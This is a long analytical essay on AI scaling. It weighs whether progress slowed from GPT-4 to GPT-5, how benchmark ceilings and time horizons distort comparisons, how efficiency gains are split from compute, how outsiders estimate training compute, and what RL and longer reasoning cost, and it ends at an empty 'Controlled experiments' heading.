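New Scientist reported that GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller on many benchmarks than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. For its reply to this coverage, *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, Obsolete asked the reporter which benchmarks showed this. The reporter named MMLU and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table adds METR's time horizon, which has no maximum.

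| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | A few points higher |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| METR time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

Scores on HumanEval rose 67 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 26 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But GPT-4 already scored 67%, so GPT-5 could gain at most 33 points, and it gained about four-fifths of them.

Epoch AI tried to avoid the ceiling by using different tests for the two steps. It found dramatic gains in both cases on tests that the earlier model had struggled with. For GPT-5, these included GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of the MATH mathematics test, and the mock AIME. Obsolete points to a large gain on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

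Epoch AI says its choice of tests was subjective, and the way it chose them inflates the gain for both steps. The comparison is still good evidence against a stall, but it can't show which step was larger. A smaller bias may lower GPT-5's measured gain, because Epoch AI could not find the original GPT-4's scores on the three tests and used scores from later, probably better versions.

The time horizon allows a more direct comparison. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Obsolete takes this as a sign of a relative slowdown, but notes that GPT-5 arrived sooner. The horizon doubled 5.2 times in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and 4.6 times in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That is one doubling about every 6.6 months, then one every 6.2 months, which is effectively the same pace given how uncertain individual horizons are.

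A steady pace doesn't mean that the return to compute was steady, because the two steps used very different amounts of it. Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Another such step would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which had used roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That works out to 2.6 doublings per tenfold increase in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and more than 4.6 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. These figures don't show that the return to scaling nearly doubled, because much of GPT-5's improvement came from reinforcement learning. For the same reason, a small gain from GPT-5 would not have shown that the return had collapsed.

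### Why GPT-5's step looked small

People who tried GPT-5 in August 2025 mostly compared it with models that were a few months old. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page gives the model a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 147 for both xAI's Grok 4 and an OpenAI model released two months earlier. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the AIME, compared with 88.9% for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 beat Claude Opus 4.1 by 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, but scored 10% on ARC-AGI-2, where Grok 4 scored 16%.

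GPT-5's score on GPQA Diamond was less surprising because earlier releases had already raised scores to about the same level. Epoch AI's data show Claude 2 at 35% in July 2023, Claude 3 Opus at 47% in February 2024, o1-mini at 60% in September 2024 and Grok 4 at 87% in July 2025. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored in about the same range, according to Wildeford's *GPT-5*. Someone switching to GPT-5 from Claude 2 would have seen a gain of about 50 points, but almost none from Grok 4.

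GPT-4 had far fewer competitors when it was released. It held the top ECI score for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it, the lead changed 17 times, and a typical leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI concludes in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that the faster pace of releases explains the disappointment with GPT-5 better than a slowdown in progress does.

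Frequent releases probably do explain the disappointment, but companies may have been releasing models often because none of them had a big advance to wait for. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that large increases in reinforcement learning might produce a sudden leap in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that time horizons were growing perhaps 50% faster than their historical rate, but that no very large jump had occurred, even though several companies had trained models much bigger than GPT-4.

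### GPT-4.5 and the return to pretraining

GPT-4.5 is the nearest public case of a generation that a developer made mainly by adding pretraining. OpenAI's chief system architect described the project as "aiming for another 10x jump", in an interview that Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes. The model did not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini at high reasoning effort:

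| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| MMMLU (MMLU in other languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

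GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It gained 24 points on factual questions and 18 on science, and solved about eight more of the 30 problems on the AIME. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model, was far ahead in mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the system card that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and scored below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities. GPT-4.5 also cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and regarded this as a disaster.

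The comparison with o3-mini explains why OpenAI changed direction, but it only shows how attractive a rival method was. Judging whether returns to pretraining had diminished requires knowing how much improvement a tenfold increase in compute should have produced.

tmychow made such an estimate from Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, so their recipes should have been similar. tmychow fitted the relation between their pretraining compute and their benchmark scores, then extended it to GPT-4.5's estimated compute of ten times GPT-4's 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicted, or better. This is evidence against a sharp fall in returns, but it assumes that a curve for Meta's models also applies to OpenAI's. If OpenAI's post-training was better, it could have hidden a shortfall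 in pretraining. As one reader of the post pointed out, nobody can separate the two without access to the models as they were before post-training.

Toby Ord, the philosopher whose essay on the scaling laws appeared earlier, thinks this tenfold increase achieved less than previous ones. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, researchers needed entirely new benchmarks to measure what it could do. GPT-4.5's improvement, in Ord's view, covered only about half the range of one benchmark, and leaks suggested that OpenAI was disappointed as well. He sees no reason to think that pretraining loss departed from its trend. Instead, he argues that lowering the loss can stop adding useful ability. A model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep getting better at prediction as it saw more rhymes, but it would not become much more capable. GPT-4 had already learned from most of the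 world's books, so training on the remaining text may have added similarly little ability.

Critics of the view that returns diminished argue that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test of practical programming work, so pretraining was still producing gains of the usual size. They think OpenAI moved to reinforcement learning because additional spending there would produce even larger gains. Ord replies that benchmarks are replaced too quickly to settle the question, and that people who see a smaller jump have no greater burden of proof than people who don't.

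The SWE-bench argument is weaker than the 13-fold rise from GPT-4 Turbo's 2.8% to GPT-4.5's 38.0% suggests. GPT-4o had already reached 30.7%, and tmychow estimates that it was several times smaller than GPT-4. About four-fifths of the 35-point rise therefore came before GPT-4.5 and, if that estimate is right, without a larger model. OpenAI's figures are also its best internal results, and may partly reflect a better harness than the one used for GPT-4 Turbo's score.

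METR's time horizon gives the critics better support. The system card reports a horizon of about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, six times GPT-4's 5 minutes. If GPT-4 used 100 times GPT-3's compute and had 36 times its horizon, then each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the horizon by six. On this rough measure, GPT-4.5 gained as much from its tenfold increase as GPT-4 did from each of its two. However, METR's figure came from quick experiments on an early version of the model, with a harness designed for o1. Post-training also improved between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and again in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and the two improvements may not have been equally large.

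GPT-4.5 does not seem to have fallen below the benchmark trend, which counts against the claim that pretraining had stopped working. Ord's narrower claim, that the same step on the trend was worth less in practice, could still be true.

### Small gains per step, much longer tasks

Even if gains on ordinary benchmarks were shrinking, models could be getting better at long tasks at a steady rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show this with a short calculation. Suppose that a task requires n steps in a row, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The model completes the task with probability pⁿ. The number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is

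H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would be hard to detect on most benchmarks, but it makes H ten times longer. When errors are rare, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H.

The next table turns the calculation round and gives the accuracy a model needs for each doubling of task length.

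| Steps completed half the time | Accuracy needed per step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 |

A benchmark of single steps would show progress fading away, while a benchmark of long tasks would show exponential growth.

To see whether real models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion to 27 billion, and told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect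 on the first turn. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink as the models grew. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, because they had at most four sizes from each family.

The experiments also contradict the formula's main assumption, that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. A model that stayed 99.5% accurate would last 138 turns before its chance of an unbroken record fell to half. Qwen3 32B, the best of these models, fell below half within 15. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes a model saw in its own record, the more often it was wrong on turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with a long record if it was correct, but size did not protect them from a record full of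 errors. Training models to reason did protect them, and Qwen3's reasoning versions were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong.

Self-conditioning makes models fail sooner than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out self-correction, which delays failure. A model that caught and repaired half of its mistakes could get about twice as far before failing.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers leading models could add up in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be 99.99% accurate per step, or wrong about once in 9,800 steps, and Grok 4 would be 99.94% accurate, or wrong about once in 1,700. GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored nearly the same on GPQA Diamond, yet GPT-5 could do an addition task almost six times as long. But adding numbers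 is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing it well is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

The calculation also doesn't include the compute needed to improve accuracy. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halved a model's errors per step. The length of the tasks it could complete would double each time, but the length gained per unit of compute would fall by 80%. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model's economic value may depend on the length of the tasks it can do, since employers often pay people for their time. If value rose in proportion to length, a developer would spend ten times as much on training to double the value of each completed task, which could be profitable only if customers bought enough completed tasks.

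## How much of a generation's gain comes from more compute?

Probably less than half of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 came from more training compute. Outsiders can't estimate this share even roughly for many newer models, because developers rarely disclose training compute and usually change the data, algorithms and post-training at the same time. Researchers have instead tried to measure how quickly training methods improve in general, and their estimates differ by large factors.

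### Effective compute

One way to compare these causes is to express better methods as extra compute. If a new training recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a level that took the old recipe 10²⁵, it is ten times as efficient. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Suppose a new generation scores 20 points higher on an index, and its developer used ten times the compute and a recipe ten times as efficient. Effective compute rose 100-fold, which is two tenfold steps, so each step added 10 points. Someone who knew only about the compute would attribute all 20 points to it and expect 20 more from the next tenfold increase. If efficiency then stayed the same, the actual gain would be 10.

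The table shows how the estimated return depends on the efficiency gain, with the 20 points and the tenfold increase in compute held fixed.

| Gain in efficiency | Rise in effective compute | Points per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 20 |
| 3× | 30× | 13.5 |
| 10× | 100× | 10 |
| 30× | 300× | 8.1 |

These figures assume that the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute.

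Efficiency is also hard to observe. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method of estimating it with the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Efficiency is likewise the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so calculating it requires knowing the return to compute first, for example from models trained with the same recipe on different amounts of compute. Errors in the compute figure also carry over to the efficiency figure. If an outsider's estimate of the new model's compute is three times the true figure, the estimated efficiency gain will be a third of its true size.

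### Estimates from published models

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on three standard tests of text prediction. They then took the Chinchilla formula for loss and let the effective number of parameters and tokens grow with the year of publication, Y:

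N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and the fitted rates a and b describe how quickly better methods made each parameter and each token more effective. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, so efficiency rose about 2.8-fold per year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time was about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues themselves doubt the fast end of that range.

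Extended from 2014 to 2023, their estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Counted in tenfold increases, algorithms contributed 4.3 and compute contributed 6, so compute supplied nearly 60% of the combined rise. But no comparison in their data directly shows an efficiency gain of even 10,000 times. The estimate also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out what post-training adds to a benchmark score.

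The later Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues, which introduced the scale behind the ECI, estimated efficiency from benchmark scores instead. It found faster gains than earlier work did, but the results were broadly consistent. One would expect a somewhat higher figure because benchmark scores also reflect post-training.

Their scale allows a rough estimate of how much of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 came from more training compute. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65, for a total gain of 1.05 units. The 0.56 units between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 probably came without any increase in training compute. That leaves at most 0.49 units, or 47% of the total, for the tenfold increase between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI's methods presumably improved during those 23 months as well. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every 8 months,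 efficiency rose about sevenfold, and compute accounts for only 0.26 units, a quarter of the total. The share is about 35% if the halving time was 22 months and about 10% if it was 2 months.

### Data and model design

"Efficiency" covers both better data and better models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (architecture and training settings) and a public text dataset. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

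The 2019 data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and amounted to only about 9 billion tokens. The newest collections draw on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers use trained classifiers to select text likely to improve a model. Because loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data, Patel and Han used average scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks. These scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random seeds.

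At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together, they multiply to a gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times per year. On a log scale, data supplied about two-thirds of that gain.

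The split may be quite different for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, ten million times as much. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful selection helps it a lot. A large model can absorb more text of mixed quality, and strict selection may leave so little that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times, which makes training less effective. Patel and Han also point out that the experiment captures little of one of the main benefits of better model design. Many innovations keep very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a small run wouldn't have had those problems.

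If the split holds for large models, past efficiency gains may be hard to repeat, because developers can select only so much good text from a web that grows slowly. Text written by models might make up for the shortage, but Patel and Han did not test this.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements help large models more than small ones, which makes it difficult to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, faced this problem when they tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and replaced individual components with older versions. They measured how much more compute the older versions needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of two in compute.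 Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted improvement of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured improvement was 7.9 times.

They next trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets, and added the effect of Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data:

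| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7× |
| Changes that help about equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude, and both help more at larger scales. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for data and other changes they had not tested.

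The size of the LSTM effect is uncertain because it depends on a long extrapolation from tiny models, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. An appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models* reaches a different conclusion, that changes in how steeply loss falls with scale contributed very little. But that analysis used published models, whose compute and publication dates rose together, so it could not easily distinguish a better method from one that benefits more from scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that this overlap may have inflated the historical efficiency estimate about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments varied scale directly, so they are better evidence that the effect exists, though not of its size.

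The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on which old method is used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, every year with the same recipe but with compute growing at the historical rate. Each model is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so progress relative to that baseline is zero. But efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% per year, even though the recipe never changes.

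*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this problem:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. The algorithms help only to the extent that there is enough compute to use them. The numbers below are invented.

| | A | T | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Better algorithms only | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
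| More compute only | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a developer adds compute and improves its algorithms, and the two changes together multiply capability by 100. If the developer adds the compute first, each change appears to contribute a factor of ten. If it improves the algorithms first, they appear to contribute nothing, and compute the whole factor of 100. Both accounts fit the facts, so there is no single answer to how much compute contributed.

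Over one generation the ambiguity is usually smaller. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But the company could train another model with the new algorithms and only the old 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the new algorithms were 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. Effective compute rose tenfold, and compute accounts for 48% of the rise by the first calculation and 60% by the second.

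Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress often enough to keep this difference small, and wants them to publish the data needed to check. Comparing a 2026 model with one from 2019 would leave much more room for disagreement.

### Distillation

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs, can make a gain from compute look like a gain from efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a small model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The small model matches an older model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On a chart of released models, training would appear to have become five times as efficient. But the developer used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train both models, more than twice what the older model took.

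Counting all of the large model's compute isn't always fair either. If that model helped to train ten small models, each one's share would be 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing its total to 2 × 10²⁵, and the efficiency gain would be 2.5 times. Outsiders seldom know whether a released model was trained with help from a larger one. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from one of Anthropic's larger models.

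### How outsiders estimate training compute

This accounting requires a figure for training compute, which is often unavailable. Our World in Data reports that Epoch AI's database contains 1,102 notable models and has no compute figure for about half of them, including many of the newest leading models. The highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is for GPT-6 Astra.

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, one can estimate the training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate counts only the active parameters, those the model uses for each token. If the developer reveals the hardware instead, one can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieve. For example, 25,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations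 per second, running for 90 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 60%, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶.

Without either kind of information, estimators have to work from indirect clues such as the model's price. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This matches a model with 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter:

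6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

In December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models had used less than 10²⁶, Nesov revised the assumptions. If chips achieve a smaller share of their top speed when they run the model, each token costs more to produce, so the same price implies a smaller model. Nesov's new guess was 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

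6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

The new compute estimate is about a quarter of the old one. Compute grows with the square of model size, because a larger model is assumed to train on proportionally more text, so reducing the size by 31% roughly halves the compute. Halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. Neither assumption would have seemed unreasonable beforehand.

Even an accurate count of operations can mislead, because operations differ in numerical precision. Older chips can do about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so two runs on the same chips for the same time can differ about twofold in FLOP. Researchers who want to test how benchmark scores depend on compute also can't estimate a model's compute from its scores, because the estimate would rest on an assumed relationship between the two.

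### Anthropic's disclosure

Nesov revised the estimate because of a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws. On 4 December 2026, McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much compute goes into Claude. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

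McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Jared Kaplan made a similar argument in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published the same day. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any training run.

The statement is more informative than any outside guess, but it gives no figure for a particular model, and "most" allows for important exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Readers therefore can't calculate from the statement how much compute rose from one Claude generation to the next.

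A chart of scores against assumed compute can easily misstate the return to scaling. Suppose a chart puts an older model at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its successor at 3 × 10²⁶, with a gain of 20 points. The apparent return is 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the successor actually used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compute only tripled, and the apparent return rises to about 42 points per tenfold increase.

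This doesn't mean compute was twice as valuable as people had thought. Suppose the developer's own ladder shows a return of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. Effective compute must still have risen 100-fold to produce the 20-point gain, so the correction raises the estimated efficiency gain from 10-fold to 33-fold and lowers compute's contribution from 10 points to about 5. If the chart had overstated both models' compute by the same factor, the correction would have moved both models left on the chart without changing the slope.

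Charts that combine several developers can also mislead, because the developers may use different training methods. If GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a Claude model with a similar score took less than 10²⁶, a line through the two would suggest that more than nine times the compute brought no improvement, even if the Claude model had been trained more efficiently. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures.

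The company may also have needed a lot of compute overall, even if its training runs were small. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that presumably pays for serving customers. But according to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. If those experiments led to the better algorithms, some of the gain that the accounting assigns to efficiency also came from compute. A company that stopped expanding its research compute might then find fewer improvements, even if it kept its final training runs the same size.

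## What do gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning cost?

Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning both raise benchmark scores, but each further gain of the same size tends to take several times as much compute as the last. Better methods have offset much of this increase, and the price of reaching a given score has fallen quickly. When a new reasoning model beats its predecessor, the gain may therefore come from more RL, better methods, or more compute spent on each answer.

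### OpenAI's o1 chart

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, with two graphs of its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. One shows accuracy rising with the compute used for RL training, and the other shows it rising with inference compute, as o1 reasons for longer. Both graphs have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and the points in each lie close to a straight line.

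OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its charts. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reads each axis as covering about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so raising accuracy from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much compute.

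The table turns these slopes into money, with invented starting costs of 10 cents per question for inference and $100,000 for RL training.

| Accuracy | Inference cost per question | RL training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.10 | $100,000 |
| 35% | $0.32 | $1 million |
| 50% | $1.00 | $10 million |
| 65% | $3.16 | $100 million |
| 80% | $10.00 | $1 billion |

Each of these 15-point steps looks the same on OpenAI's axes, but the first step made through RL costs $900,000 and the last costs $900 million.

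A developer pays for RL once but pays for inference on every question, so the method with the steeper line can still cost more overall. In the example, going from 65% to 80% costs either $900 million once for RL or an extra $6.84 per question for longer reasoning. RL is cheaper if the developer expects to answer more than about 130 million such questions. For the step from 20% to 35%, the break-even point is about 4 million questions.

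RL training and longer reasoning also depend on each other. Ord compared an early reasoning model with the model it was built from and found that RL notably improved performance even at the same reasoning length. The larger improvement came from reasoning for about 30 times as long, which was productive only because of the RL training. A before-and-after comparison of such models therefore measures both effects together.

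### When a higher score comes from a bigger budget

A few months after o1, OpenAI presented o3, which scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 32% for the best version of o1. Many people took this as three months of progress. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord points out that the most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3.

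The published chart had no results for the two models at the same cost, so it could not show how much better o3 was for the same money. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. Ord thought o3 probably was more efficient but considered the evidence weak. Assuming the computing cost of a given result fell about fourfold per year, he estimated that achieving o3's score would become a thousand times cheaper in about five years. On that view, OpenAI had shown performance that ordinary progress would make affordable around 2030.

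A straight line on a logarithmic axis is also weak evidence that a model reasons well. Researchers have produced similar lines by running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer, which works when answers are easy to check. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this brute-force method, but OpenAI's chart doesn't show by how much. A steeper line than brute force produces, or a curve that levels off at a higher score, would be more convincing evidence.

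### Ord's estimate for RL

For evidence beyond o1, Ord used a graph from the launch of o3, which shows accuracy on a version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute rose about 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. This fits the slope of the original chart. He also compared o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much RL training, and found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to reach the same score. This suggests that increasing RL training tenfold improves scores about as much as tripling inference.

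Ord then asked how much more RL compute would match the gain from a full GPT generation, which used to take about 100 times the pretraining compute. Earlier estimates by Jones and by Epoch AI suggest that matching that gain with inference takes about 1,000 times the inference compute, or three factors of ten. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, it needs six, or a million-fold increase.

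That figure depends heavily on the exchange rate. If ten times the RL had the same effect as four times the inference, instead of about three, the answer would be roughly 100,000-fold. At 2.5 times the inference, it would be about 35 million-fold. The evidence for the rate comes from a few OpenAI charts, mostly showing results on one kind of mathematics test, and from models that may have differed in more than RL. Ord also notes that GPT-5 matched o3's scores with about a third of the tokens, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not published how much RL it used. The Jones estimate comes from a study of board games. Ord calls the result an educated guess, and it is much better evidence that RL scales poorly than it is for any particular number.

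### The small base

Even if RL scales poorly, its early gains could take little extra compute, because developers started with so little RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model whose RL training used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. The table shows how total training compute grows as RL increases and pretraining stays the same.

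| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.1× |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11.0 | 5.5× |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2× |

Ord supposes that o1 was in the first row and o3 in the second. If so, OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold with only about 9% more total training compute. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Beyond that row, another tenfold increase in RL takes several times as much compute for the whole training run.

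People who defend RL scaling and people who doubt it can both cite the small base, because it explains why the gains of 2024 and 2025 were worth the money and why their cost is a poor guide to the cost of later gains. In October 2025 Ord expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase in RL and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, gains would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every answer.

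Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepts much of this reasoning but thinks Ord underestimates how fast costs fall, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). Denain estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. This is a good answer to the worry about longer reasoning, but it helps less with RL training. Cheaper inference makes RL cheaper, since the model generates many attempts at each problem, but even a tenfold saving every year would take six years to offset a million-fold increase.

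Developers can also improve their RL methods instead of scaling them up, but the million-fold estimate assumes that they don't. The models of 2026 are far ahead of GPT-5, yet Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including post-training. Ord may have been right that nobody could afford another huge increase in RL with the methods of 2025, but he seems to have underestimated how much developers could gain without one.

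### Controlled experiments

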